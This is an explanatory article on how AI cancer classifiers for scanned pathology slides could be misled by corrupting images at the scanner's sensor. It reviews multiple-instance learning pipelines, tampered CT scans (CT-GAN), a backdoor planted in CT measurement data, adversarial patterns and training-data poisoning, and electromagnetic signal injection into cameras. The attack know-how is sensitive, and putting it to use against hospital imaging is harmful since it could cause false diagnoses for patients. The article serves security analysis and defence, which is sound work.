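# Sensor-level manipulation of AI cancer classifiers for whole-slide pathology images

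## How a glass slide becomes a cancer prediction

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan the glass slides into image files, which pathologists can view on a screen and software can analyze. A cancer classifier takes a whole-slide image, the digital image of an entire glass slide, and returns one answer, such as "suspicious for cancer" or "not suspicious". Sensor-level manipulation is the deliberate corruption of that image during capture, before there is a finished file to check. Whether this would change the classifier's answer depends on the steps between the glass slide and the prediction.

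### From tissue to image file

A laboratory fixes the tissue in formaldehyde, embeds it in paraffin wax and cuts it into sections 2–5 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) thick, as Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, a guide for programmers new to pathology. Sections this thin are almost transparent, so laboratories routinely stain them with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding material pink. The exact shades differ between laboratories, and from day to day within one, so slides vary in colour even before they are scanned.

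The scanner is a motorised microscope with a camera. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes its parts in guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Performance Assessment of Digital Pathology Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2016). A lamp and condenser light the slide, lenses carry a magnified image to the sensor, and a stage moves in steps of less than a micrometre. The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements that turn the brightness and colour at each point into numbers. Before the scanner writes a file, its internal software adjusts exposure and white balance and compensates for defective pixels and uneven sensitivity.

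One exposure covers only a small patch of tissue, so the scanner combines many. Area scanners photograph one rectangular field after another, usually with overlap, and software stitches the fields together. Misalignment or uneven lighting can leave visible seams. Line scanners sweep the slide in long strips, which leaves fewer seams but sometimes produces faint bands along the direction of travel.

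A large sample scanned at 40× magnification produces an image of more than 100,000 × 100,000 pixels and a file of over 10 gigabytes, according to Dammak and colleagues. The FDA guidance gives 1–20 gigabytes as the usual range. At 0.25 µm per pixel, a common figure for 40×, 100,000 pixels span 25 millimetres of glass. The file normally holds the full-resolution image and a series of smaller copies, so a viewer can zoom in and out as on a digital map.

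### From image file to feature vectors

An ordinary image network can't take in ten billion pixels at once. In *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images*, Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 470 slides contain as many pixels as ImageNet, a standard training collection of more than 14 million photographs. Shrinking a slide image to fit would erase the detail of the cells, so software cuts the image into pieces instead. Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2021) published a typical pipeline in *Data-efficient and weakly supervised computational pathology on whole-slide images*.

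The program first removes empty glass. It loads a copy of the slide shrunk about 32-fold, measures each pixel's colour saturation and keeps the regions above a threshold, since bare glass has hardly any colour. It then fills small gaps and discards specks. Dammak and colleagues warn that simple thresholds work poorly on tissue that barely stands out from the background, such as fat. Some developers use a trained network instead. Tissue left out at this step never reaches the classifier, even if it contains cancer.

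Next the program cuts the remaining area into square tiles of 256 × 256 pixels. At 0.5 µm per pixel, the usual resolution for 20× magnification, each tile is about an eighth of a millimetre wide. The number of tiles depends mostly on how much tissue the surgeon removed. In Lu and colleagues' lung data, a needle biopsy gave 820 tiles on average and a surgical resection gave 24,714. Their public lymph-node slides, which they divided into tiles at 40×, averaged 41,802.

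A feature extractor then turns each tile into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A colour tile of 256 × 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers. Lu and colleagues reduced these to 1,024 with ResNet50, a network trained on ImageNet to recognise everyday objects. Newer pipelines tend to use pathology foundation models, which are large extractors pretrained on many slides and reused for many tasks. Dammak and colleagues list Virchow2, UNI and Phikon as examples.

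In this design the extractor runs once per tile, and every later step uses only the feature vectors. Corrupted pixels can therefore affect the prediction only by changing which tissue the mask keeps or by changing the feature vectors. A stripe that does neither has no effect on the prediction, even if it is obvious on a screen.

### One label for thousands of tiles

Training a tile classifier ordinarily requires pathologists to outline the tumour on every training slide. Their time is expensive, so the resulting collections are small. CAMELYON16, a public benchmark for finding breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, was among the largest of its kind with 400 slides. But hospital records already contain diagnoses for whole slides, and Campanella and colleagues used these to assemble 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients without outlining any tumours. Some labels describe the patient and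 have no location on the tissue, such as survival and response to treatment, which Sharma, Liu and Rantalainen (2025) mention in *A method for spatial interpretation of weakly supervised deep learning models*.

However, a slide's label gives little information about any particular tile. A prostate biopsy can be cancerous because of a few glands that cover less than 1% of the tissue, so copying the label "cancer" onto all its tiles would mislabel nearly all of them. When Lu and colleagues tried this shortcut as a comparison, it worked reasonably well on kidney tumours, probably because tumour fills much of those slides, but poorly on lymph nodes, where the deposits are small and scattered.

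Multiple-instance learning (MIL) avoids the problem by training on groups of items when only the group has a label. The group is called a bag and each item an instance; here the bag is the slide and the instances are its tiles. The standard assumption is that a slide is positive if at least one of its tiles is positive, and negative only if every tile is negative. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write this for a slide with K tiles, whose labels y_1 to y_K are each 0 or 1 and remain unknown during training:

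Y = max(y_1, …, y_K)

This approach suits cancer detection, where one small cluster of malignant cells is enough to make a slide positive. It works less well for tasks with no negative class, such as choosing between two types of lung cancer, and Lu and colleagues designed their method partly for such tasks.

### Combining the tiles

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) divide MIL models into three parts in their survey *Advances in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Analysis*. The extractor turns tile k into a feature vector h_k, the aggregator combines all the vectors into one vector z for the slide, and the predictor turns z into a score. The aggregator must accept any number of tiles. In Ilse and colleagues' formulation, it must also give the same result regardless of the order of the tiles.

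Max pooling follows most directly from the standard assumption. In its simplest form the model gives every tile its own cancer score s_k, and the slide takes the highest:

s = max_k s_k

When the aggregator works on feature vectors instead, it takes the maximum separately at each position in the vector. Campanella and colleagues achieved an AUROC of 0.986 on prostate biopsies with the simple form. AUROC is the probability that a random cancer slide scores higher than a random cancer-free slide, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also called the method "not robust", because one misclassified tile is enough to turn a healthy slide positive. Training is also inefficient, because the network learns only from the top-scoring tiles of each slide. The same researchers concluded that good performance generally needed at least 10,000 slides.

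Mean pooling goes to the other extreme and gives every tile an equal share:

z = (1/K) Σ_k h_k

Averaging limits how much any single tile can distort the prediction, but it also limits the effect of a small tumour. If 50 tiles out of 10,000 show cancer, they account for half a percent of the weight in the average.

Attention pooling, which Ilse and colleagues introduced for this setting, lets the model learn the shares:

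z = Σ_k a_k h_k

a_k = exp(e_k) / Σ_j exp(e_j), where e_k = wᵀ tanh(V h_k)

Here e_k is a learned score for tile k. The matrix V and the vector w are learned during training along with the rest of the model, and tanh maps any input to a value between −1 and 1. The second line is a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score to make it positive, then divides by the total so that the attention weights a_k add up to 1.

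The exponential gives high-scoring tiles much more weight. Suppose that in the slide with 50 cancerous tiles among 10,000, the learned score of each cancerous tile is 6 points above that of the others. Since exp(6) is about 403, the 50 tiles now receive roughly two-thirds of the total weight, compared with half a percent under mean pooling. Because the weights sum to 1, a tile can gain weight only if others lose it.

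Developers often colour the slide by attention weight to show which areas the model relied on. These maps need careful reading. Ilse and colleagues describe the weights as a proxy for tile-level scores. A high weight means that a tile contributed a lot to z, but the predictor must still convert z into a prediction.

Two later designs, CLAM and TransMIL, appear throughout the literature. CLAM (Lu and colleagues) keeps a variant of attention pooling but gives each diagnosis its own attention weights. During training, the network must also learn to separate the tiles with the highest attention from those with the lowest. TransMIL (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2021) uses self-attention, in which the vector for each tile takes in information from the others, instead of treating tiles as independent. It also encodes where each tile lies on the slide.

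CLAM's extra task was meant to reduce the amount of training data needed, and Lu and colleagues often exceeded an AUROC of 0.9 with several hundred slides. TransMIL was motivated by how pathologists work, since they also consider an area's surroundings when judging it. On CAMELYON16, the two papers report AUROCs of 0.936 for CLAM and 0.931 for TransMIL. The difference is small compared with CLAM's 95% confidence interval of 0.890 to 0.983, so it is no reason to prefer either model. Their designs may matter more for corrupted images, because a damaged tile in TransMIL can also change the vectors of undamaged tiles.

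### The threshold, and where hospitals use it

The predictor outputs a number, usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns it into a class. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of cancer slides the model classifies correctly, but lowers specificity, the share of cancer-free slides it classifies correctly. Campanella and colleagues estimated that their system would let pathologists set aside 65–75% of slides without missing any cancer slides, but such an estimate holds only at a particular threshold. Corrupting an image changes the reported class only if it moves the score across the threshold. A large change in the score may not do this, while a tiny change can if the score was already near the threshold.

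Paige Prostate is software that looks for cancer in prostate needle biopsies. *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer*, a briefing from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), traces it to the MIL method of Campanella and colleagues. The software applies a fixed threshold to the network's output to label each slide "suspicious" or "not suspicious", according to the FDA record reproduced by Innolitics. The US device database AccessGUDID lists the product as in commercial distribution. According to its entry, the pathologist reviews the slide first, and if the software then finds suspicious tissue, it marks the single most likely spot for a second look.

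To authorise the software, the FDA evaluated a study of this assisted reading, in which 16 pathologists read 527 slide images with and without the software. With it, their detection of cancer on individual slides improved by 7.3% on average. The FDA also forbids using the output as the primary diagnosis. A pathologist therefore sees a wrong prediction before it can affect a patient, but is looking at the same scan as the software.

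Use in 2026 extends beyond this product, and much of it is research. Dammak and colleagues describe slide-level models for diagnosing cancer, grading tumours, predicting survival or response to treatment, and inferring genetic mutations from the look of the tissue. *Leica Biosystems Adds Pathology Products to AI Store* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the scanner maker added two Paige products to its software store in September 2026. The products were announced as offering "actionable research insights", a more modest purpose than diagnosis.

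### Four ways to get a wrong answer from good tissue

Sensor-level manipulation is easy to confuse with three other problems, because all four can end in the same wrong prediction.

In sensor-level manipulation, an attacker makes a scanner's camera output numbers that don't match the light falling on its sensor. For example, an attacker might use electromagnetic interference to add a false signal while the scanner reads a lymph-node slide. The scanner would correct, stitch and save the false numbers as usual. The glass slide would be undamaged, and nobody would have touched the file after the scanner wrote it. This example is hypothetical. Researchers have interfered with cameras and have attacked slide classifiers with altered files, but no published experiment appears to combine the two.

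A post-capture perturbation is a deliberate change to the pixels of a saved image file. An intruder in a hospital's image archive might alter a prostate biopsy image so that its score drops below the threshold. If the scanner had recorded a digital fingerprint of the original file when saving it, the altered copy would no longer match. The same check would not detect interference with the scanner, because the false signal would already be in the file when the scanner recorded the fingerprint.

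Scanner shift is the unintended difference between images of the same tissue from different scanners or settings, with no attacker involved. To test CLAM under these conditions, Lu and colleagues scanned lung slides on a second scanner, a 3DHistech model with a different pixel size. They reported that CLAM adapted well without retraining. Individual scans also go wrong by accident. The routine slides that Campanella and colleagues collected included some with stripes and blurred regions, so a striped image is weak evidence of an attack.

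An attacker could poison a model's training data before the patient's slide exists, for example by adding cancerous slides labeled "benign" to the archive a hospital trains on. If those slides all showed one uncommon growth pattern, the trained model would tend to miss that pattern in unaltered scans. Training from slide labels leaves some room for this because nobody checks the individual tiles. Ordinary record-keeping also introduces errors. When pathologists reviewed the mistakes that Campanella and colleagues' model made on the test slides, they found 37 cases in which the recorded diagnosis disagreed with the tissue. The researchers judged their training robust to such noise, but scattered clerical errors are a much milder test than deliberately misleading labels.

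## Why microscopy imaging systems are exposed

A slide image can be corrupted at any point between the glass slide and the archive, and different people have access to each point. For example, a coverslip supplier has no access to the hospital network, and an intruder on that network may have no physical access to the scanner. The table lists these points in order.

| Stage | What someone could alter | Access needed | What might reveal it |
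|---|---|---|---|
| Glass slide and coverslip | Marks or fine patterns on the glass | Factory, supplier or laboratory bench | Inspection under a microscope; a fresh section from the same tissue |
| Lamp, lenses and stage | Colour, brightness, focus | Hands on the scanner or its service settings | Calibration; the same fault on many slides |
| Sensor | The numbers for each pixel | Presence near the scanner, or equipment left there, during the scan | Visible stripes or noise; a second scan |
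| Scanner computer | Pixels before the file exists | Control of that computer | Security software; a second scan on another machine |
| Network | The file on its way to storage | A foothold in the hospital network | Encryption, signatures |
| Archive and viewer | The stored file | A stolen password or a software flaw | Signatures, access logs |

Some of these rows have stronger evidence than others. Researchers have intercepted medical scans on a real hospital network, but attacks on the sensor are supported only by reasoning and a few experiments on related problems.

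### Before the file exists

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a faint noise pattern that makes pathology foundation models produce misleading feature vectors. Their paper, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, maps the ways an attacker could get such a pattern into an image. Physical-domain attacks happen before the slide is scanned. Someone tampers with slides or coverslips during manufacture or distribution, and the scanner then records the pattern together with the tissue. Digital-domain attacks happen after scanning, when compromised software alters the image in transmission or storage. This includes images that people upload from personal devices for a second opinion, which an attacker could intercept on the way or at the web portal.

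The tampered coverslip is a proposal, and the accuracy losses that Wang and colleagues measured came from patterns they had added to digital images. A pattern on glass would also have to survive the lenses and the focusing. It might have to line up with the tiles too, which nobody could arrange at the coverslip factory. Ordinary flaws in a slide can spoil an image without such precision. The survey *Computational Pathology* (2023) reports that air bubbles and tissue folds interfere with the scanner's choice of focus points and leave blurred regions.

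Someone with access to the scanner could also dim the lamp or shift the focus. Either change would affect many slides and look like poor maintenance. Scanners report some faults, and the review *Digitization of Pathology Labs* (2023) lists several, including slides stuck to the robotic arm (0.7% of slides in one laboratory), unreadable barcodes (0.5–1.2%) and camera errors. These reports help when a part stops working, but a scanner may report nothing if its camera delivers false but plausible pixel values.

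Wang and colleagues don't give the sensor its own category in their map, and they list slide scanners under the digital domain. Their procedure for tracing an attack does allow for a compromised scanner. If a detection program flags an image, the laboratory scans the slide again. If the new image passes, the fault lies in the digital infrastructure. If the program flags the new image too, the laboratory scans a reference slide known to be clean, and a flag on that slide points to the scanner.

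This works if the scanner stays compromised. But if someone interfered with only one scan, the repeat scan would show no tampering, and the laboratory would wrongly blame its network or archive.

The closest medical experiment on corrupting data before an image is formed used computed tomography (CT), in which software reconstructs an image from X-ray measurements taken from many angles. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues altered the measurements but not the reconstruction software, using chest scans from people with and without COVID-19. When they added their trigger, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in 98.4% of cases, and the reconstructed images had no obvious artefacts. Without the trigger, the classifier was right 99.2% of the time.

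However, the researchers had first trained the classifier on data containing the trigger, so that it would respond. They conclude that hackers "only need to gain access to the scanner", which is true only after someone has tampered with the model's training. They also changed the measurements by computer rather than interfering with a physical detector. The study supports the claim that a change made before the image exists can survive reconstruction and reach the classifier, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained without the trigger would give a wrong answer.

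The scanner's computer, which receives the sensor's output, has more conventional known weaknesses. In 2020, the scanner maker Leica Biosystems warned about certain versions of its Aperio VERSA system in *Network Security Vulnerability in LMS Imaging Products*. The image-acquisition software contained a vulnerable licensing component from another company. In December 2023, Leica Microsystems, which supplies microscope parts for that system, disclosed another flaw in the same component. According to its *Product Security Updates*, a remote attacker without a password could run code on a networked computer that used the software.

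Someone with that much control could, in principle, change the pixels before the scanner saves them. This would be a software attack, since the sensor would be working normally. However, any check that starts with the saved file would miss it as well.

### Intercepting CT scans in 2019

The best evidence about networks comes from radiology. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested a hospital's radiology department with its permission. One night, after cleaning staff had opened the doors, they took 30 seconds to install a small device between a CT scanner's workstation and the hospital's image archive. When they scanned a medical dummy, its images crossed the network twice. Both copies were readable, although one was sent using a protocol meant for encryption. The archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that hospitals didn't normally encrypt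 this traffic.

The researchers also built a program that adds lung tumours to a scan or removes them. It cuts out a small cube of the scan, fills in the middle with a generative adversarial network, and blends the result back in. This kind of network is a pair of neural networks, one trained to generate realistic images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers tested the program on scans from a public research collection, so no patient received a false diagnosis.

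Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. Tumours had been added to 30 scans and removed from another 30, and the remaining 20 were genuine. In the paper's detailed results, the radiologists found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours and missed it in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans with tumours removed. A lung-screening AI found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 (87%) with tumours removed. The paper's introduction gives higher figures for removals, 94% for the radiologists and 100% for the AI.

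Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals. These percentages are based on only five scans of each kind, but the radiologists' low confidence in their answers also suggests that a warning alone is weak protection.

A biopsy would often expose a false lung tumour on a scan before treatment began. A pathology slide is usually made from the biopsy itself, so there may be no later test to correct a false result. However, the laboratory can re-examine the physical slide.

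### What has changed since

The 2019 attack added a fake tumour convincing enough to fool a person. The pattern by Wang and colleagues targets only the software, and a pathologist would hardly see it. Work on detection has also grown. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compares methods for recognising tampered scans. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that in 2025 the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine published guidelines for protecting imaging departments.

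Pathology has begun to join the same networks as radiology. Hospitals keep radiology images in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS) and exchange them in a common format called DICOM. Few slide scanners complied with DICOM in 2023, according to *Computational Pathology*. Newer scanners, including Leica Biosystems' Aperio CS5 research model, can produce DICOM files directly. Michigan Medicine became the first US health system to connect a DICOM-based pathology archive to its radiology archive and hospital-wide imaging network, according to Healthcare in Europe's *From slides to PACS* (2026). Its staff explained that more laboratories are scanning their slides, the standards now exist, and AI models combining pathology with radiology need both kinds of data in one place.

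Connecting imaging systems to a network has practical benefits, such as letting staff open slides from the patient's record. It also gives an intruder more ways to reach the images and perhaps the scanner's computer, but it doesn't provide physical access to the sensor.

Most published flaws are in the software around the scanner. In May 2026, Roche's *Vulnerability in navify® Digital Pathology* disclosed one in its image-management software. If a laboratory had never changed a default password, an intruder on the network could delete or insert messages in the queues that manage uploads and analysis. Roche said the worst case was a temporary disruption of work. An earlier advisory from Leica Biosystems, *Mirth Connect Vulnerabilities Product Security Advisory*, listed the connection between its slide-management software and the laboratory's records system as potentially vulnerable, but not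 its Aperio GT 450 scanners. AuntMinnie's *Philips issues Vue PACS security advisory* reported that flaws in Philips's Vue PACS could have let an outsider view or modify data, though Philips had received no reports of anyone exploiting them.

### A valid signature on a false image

Mirsky and colleagues thought the best way to detect their attack was to have the scanner digitally sign each file. The scanner calculates a fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from this scanner and that nobody has changed it since. DICOM files have room for such signatures, but the researchers had never seen a hospital archive use them.

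A signature would have caught their altered CT scans. To see why it can't catch a corrupted sensor reading, let s be the numbers that an undisturbed sensor would produce and d the error that an attacker adds. P is the scanner's own processing, such as colour correction and stitching. The saved file f and its hash h are

f = P(s + d)

h = H(f)

The archive's software later calculates H(f′) for its copy f′ and compares the result with h. The two match as long as f′ is identical to f, whatever the value of d. The signature therefore protects a false image, in which the attacker made d large enough to hide a tumour from the classifier, just as well as a true image, in which d is zero. Encryption also protects the false file on its way to the archive, and the backup system keeps extra copies of it.

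If the camera digitally signed its own readings, the laboratory could detect changes made on the scanner's computer. But a false signal can enter the sensor's circuits before they turn the light into numbers, and the camera would then sign the wrong numbers.

This argument follows from what a hash measures, so it needs no experiment. Separately, there are three good reasons to expect that an attacker would have difficulty producing a useful d.

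### Closed rooms, second scans and pathologists

Scanners are enclosed machines in rooms with limited access. A metal casing weakens interference from outside, though there appear to be no published measurements of how well slide scanners are protected. Locked doors are less reassuring because, in a 2019 test, Mirsky and colleagues reached a CT scanner by waiting for the cleaners. They also cite a 2018 report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to insiders, some of whom may have legitimate access to the scanner room.

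Even so, attacking the sensor is harder than altering stored images. An intruder in the archive can look up a patient by name and change the image at any time. Someone attacking the sensor must be near the scanner while the right slide is under the lens, and has far less control over the result. An attacker who could do either would choose the files. That could change if hospitals began to digitally sign them, which would close the easier route.

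The second obstacle is that the laboratory still has the glass slide, which a technician can simply scan again. Repeating a CT scan means calling the patient back for another dose of radiation. *Tissue Artifact Segmentation and Severity Analysis for Automated Diagnosis* (2024) explains that rescanning can restore an image when the fault arose in the scanner, but not when it lies in the tissue. A second scan should therefore remove the effect of brief interference with the scanner. But slides are usually rescanned because the image is blurred or visibly noisy, so staff would have no such reason to rescan a slide whose image looks normal. The same scanner may also repeat the error if the source of interference is still in the room.

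The third is the pathologist, though the CT results may overstate the risk here. Mirsky and colleagues fooled radiologists with realistic anatomy. When they instead pasted ready-made tumours into scans, a radiologist recognised all ten fakes but also rejected three genuine scans. Interference with a sensor seems more likely to produce stripes, noise or a change of colour than a convincing gland. The pathologist could then reach the right diagnosis even if the software misclassified the slide, and Wang and colleagues regard this disagreement as the ultimate safeguard.

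Review by a pathologist works as a safeguard only if the pathologist forms an independent opinion and someone investigates any disagreement with the classifier. Laboratories are used to software making mistakes, so one more wrong answer might attract little attention. If a hospital used a classifier to set aside slides that look free of cancer, a pathologist might never see the affected slide.

Before relying on a digital system, laboratories also test it by comparing diagnoses made on screen with diagnoses made from the glass slides. *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (2021), from the American Society for Clinical Pathology and the College of American Pathologists, calls for at least two weeks between the two readings and an investigation if agreement falls below 95%. This should expose a scanner that produces consistently poor images, but it can't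 expose an attack that begins after the test. Even in continuous use, the threshold would be far too coarse to detect rare attacks, because corrupting one slide in a thousand could lower agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Attacks so far, and who might want one

Public reports up to early December 2026 contain no confirmed attack on a pathology scanner. Leica Biosystems' *Product Security Advisories* run to November 2026 and concern software vulnerabilities. A February 2026 advisory covered a flaw in a remote-support tool. The company said its Aperio scanners didn't contain the tool and that it knew of no exploitation in its products.

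The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because a successful attack might look like an ordinary diagnostic error and record-keeping is poor even in radiology. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Healthcare in Europe that no data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. He also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, but this is hard to assess without the data.

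Attackers have interfered with other medical equipment. *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (Martin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 they raised the temperature settings of cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service. They got in through a refrigeration supplier. *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (James, 2026) reported that units normally set to about −30 °C had been set to 110 °C. Alarms alerted the staff, and the service lost no blood products. Those alarms could work because the correct temperature for a blood store is known, whereas a slide scanner has no such reference for a piece of tissue that nobody has imaged before.

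Nobody has established who attacked the blood service or why. When the motive for an attack on healthcare is known, it is usually money. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025, according to Healthcare in Europe. In October 2026 an extortion group claimed responsibility for disrupting the University of New Mexico's hospitals (Zorz, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack*). This kind of extortion works only if the victim notices the attack, so silently altering a biopsy image would earn the attacker nothing.

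Mirsky and colleagues suggest other hypothetical motives, including insurance fraud, sabotage of research, removing a political candidate and murder. In one scenario, which fits the extortion business, an attacker alters a few scans and demands payment for revealing which ones. The hospital could find files changed after saving by checking their signatures, but if the images were corrupted in the scanner, every signature would be valid and the hospital might have to rescan its slides to find the false images.

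## How interference changes the image inside a camera

A camera measures light as electric charge, which it reads as a voltage and then converts to a number. Radio waves and other electromagnetic fields also create voltages in circuits, so someone who produces such a field on purpose can make a camera record brightness or colour that wasn't in the scene. Security researchers call this signal injection and have demonstrated it on surveillance cameras, industrial cameras, small circuit-board cameras and two microscopes. Nobody appears to have published a test on a slide scanner.

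### From light to pixel values

Each element in the sensor's grid, called a photodiode, collects more charge the more light reaches it during the exposure. The camera then reads out the grid in a fixed order, row by row. An amplifier multiplies each signal by a factor called the gain, and a converter rounds the result to a whole number, for example between 0 (black) and 255 (brightest).

A photodiode measures the amount of light but not its colour, so most colour cameras have a red, green or blue filter over each photodiode. In the usual arrangement, the Bayer pattern, rows of green and red filters alternate with rows of blue and green. Each pixel measures one colour, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a process called demosaicing. If a full-resolution tile of 256 × 256 pixels comes from such a camera, only 65,536 of its 196,608 colour values are measured directly.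 The rest are estimates, so an error in one pixel also spreads to its neighbours.

Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, put the effect of interference on a pixel into a short equation. If s is the signal from light, n the injected signal and g the gain, then

recorded value = g × (s + n)

Suppose the light produces a signal of 60 and the gain is 2, so the camera records 120. If interference adds 15 to the signal before the gain is applied, the camera records 150. A slightly brighter patch of tissue, with a signal of 75 and no interference, would also give 150. The converter receives only the sum, so later processing can't recover from that pixel's value how much of the signal came from light.

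The converter's range limits how much interference can brighten a pixel, and a pixel already at the maximum can't get any brighter. With the same gain, a signal of 120 gives 240. Adding 15 to the signal would give 270, but the converter cuts that off at 255.

Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) review more than 80 studies in *SoK* and use the same sum to describe attacks on microphones, touchscreens and thermometers. In their model, n is what remains of the attacker's signal after distance, angle and the device's casing weaken it.

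The injected signal usually appears in the image as a pattern because the camera reads its pixels in order, so a voltage that changes during the readout affects some pixels more than others. A signal that rises and falls regularly produces stripes. Even a fast signal can produce wide stripes, because the camera samples it only once per pixel and may catch it at a slightly different point in its cycle each time. This effect, called aliasing, also makes a fast wheel seem to turn slowly on film.

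In *GhostShot*, published in February 2025, Ren, Jiang and colleagues observed such stripes with the lens covered. The image should have been black, but it contained black-and-white or coloured bands.

### CCD sensors

The two main types of sensor differ in where they measure the charge. In a charge-coupled device (CCD), the charge moves from one element to the next until it reaches a shared measuring circuit at the edge of the sensor. CCDs are now rare in consumer products, but some professional and scientific cameras still use them, including microscope cameras.

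Köhler and colleagues expected this design to be vulnerable. The charge travels a long way before the camera measures it, the amplifier enlarges any error picked up on the way, and the camera measures pixels one at a time, so a fast enough signal can affect them individually. Interference changed the images from both CCD cameras they tested, an industrial camera and a surveillance camera. It had no usable effect on two cameras with CMOS sensors, the other main type.

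In a dark box, the researchers injected a conference banner so clearly that a commercial image-recognition service read the text on it. However, they couldn't synchronise their signal with the camera, so the pattern appeared at an unpredictable position and in unpredictable colours. They also assumed that an attacker could only make pixels brighter.

The practical test used barcode-reading software, which read the codes in more than 99% of images with good exposure settings and no interference. At one setting, interference reduced this to 1%, although the added noise was barely noticeable. Longer exposures made the attack less effective. Barcodes are much simpler than tissue, so these rates can't be applied to pathology images, but the result shows that software can fail on an image that still looks normal to a person.

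Ren and colleagues removed several of these limits. Their patterns were visible in normal light, could be darker as well as brighter than the scene, and appeared at chosen positions. Darkening is possible because an oscillating voltage swings below zero, so n can be negative. The researchers also produced chosen colours, which is possible because neighbouring pixels have different colour filters. A signal that raises one pixel's value and lowers the next changes the colour that the software reconstructs.

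All 15 commercial cameras tested in their original metal cases were susceptible to interference. On a scale of 0 to 255, the interference could brighten part of the image by 114 to 156 levels in the nine analogue surveillance cameras, but by only 41 to 103 in the six digital ones. Modern slide scanners are digital, so the lower figures probably apply better to them.

### Interference and a slide classifier

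GhostShot also includes a medical case, whereas other experiments have tested cameras and slide classifiers separately. The case used DSMIL, a multiple-instance classifier that combines max pooling with a form of attention, and images from CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph-node slides.

Ren and colleagues cut slide images into tiles and selected 100 samples with cancer and 100 without. They displayed the images on a monitor in front of a CCD camera. For the cancer-free samples, they injected a pattern made from features that the model had recognised as cancer elsewhere. For the cancerous samples, they injected stripes to hide the tumour.

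| Measure | No interference | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all 200 samples classified correctly) | 66% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 59% | 33% |
| Precision (share of "cancer" answers that were correct) | 68% | 37% |

The model found 59 of the 100 cancerous samples without interference and 33 with it. Judging from the accuracy figures, false alarms among the 100 cancer-free samples rose from about 27 to about 53. In one published example, the model's score for a cancer-free sample rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and in another, its score for a cancerous sample fell from 0.92 to 0.07. Accuracy with interference was about 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the injected patterns pushed the model toward wrong answers rather than just making its answers random.

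This is evidence that interfering with a camera can change a slide classifier's output. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a hospital, partly because the model was wrong on a third of undisturbed samples. That is far from clinical quality, and many of its scores may already have been close to the threshold. The researchers don't explain the low accuracy. Photographing a screen may account for some of it, especially as the camera in the case studies had only a little over half a megapixel.

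That camera, an analogue surveillance model, was also the easiest of the 15 to manipulate. It showed the largest changes in brightness in both directions. A digital camera might have given a smaller effect.

The paper tested individual tiles and reports no result for a complete slide, where thousands of undamaged tiles might outweigh a damaged one. It does not make clear whether all 200 tiles came from a single slide. It also did not compare the cancer-like pattern with untargeted noise, so it is unclear how much the pattern contributed beyond spoiling the image.

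The researchers also tested two microscopes fitted with their manufacturers' own CCD cameras. They injected the cancer pattern into the view of a kidney tissue sample and published images from before and after the injection. This shows that the method works on a microscope camera, but they report no classifier scores for these images.

In the same study, 40 people tried to pick out falsified images of various kinds. They missed 85% of the falsified cell images, more than in any other category, but each person saw only two of these. The study describes the participants as having diverse technical backgrounds, not as pathologists. Someone who doesn't know what a lymph node should look like is unlikely to notice that part of it is wrong.

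### CMOS sensors and coloured strips

Most cameras today have complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) sensors. Each pixel has its own measuring circuit, so the charge doesn't travel across the sensor. This probably explains why Köhler and colleagues found no usable effect in CMOS cameras, and why Ren and colleagues didn't see their patterns in them either.

But the camera still has to send the finished numbers to a processor, through a cable or along metal tracks on a circuit board, and interference can change a 0 to a 1 on the way. To catch such errors, many cameras add a checksum, a number calculated from the data. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the whole row if the result is different. In many commercial products, the following rows then move up to fill the gap, according to *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*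 (2024).

Moving up by one row may sound harmless, since it shifts the picture by a single pixel. The problem is the colour pattern. Suppose the software expects a row of green and red measurements:

G R G R

If the receiver has discarded that row, the next one arrives in its place:

B G B G

After the receiver discards a row, the software treats blue measurements as green and green ones as red. This mismatch continues in every row below until the receiver discards another row and the pattern lines up again, leaving a coloured strip, often purple, across the full width of the image. Two lost rows make one strip, unless they are next to each other, in which case the colours stay correct. The error check correctly rejects the corrupted data, but the image ends up with false colours over a much larger area than the interference affected.

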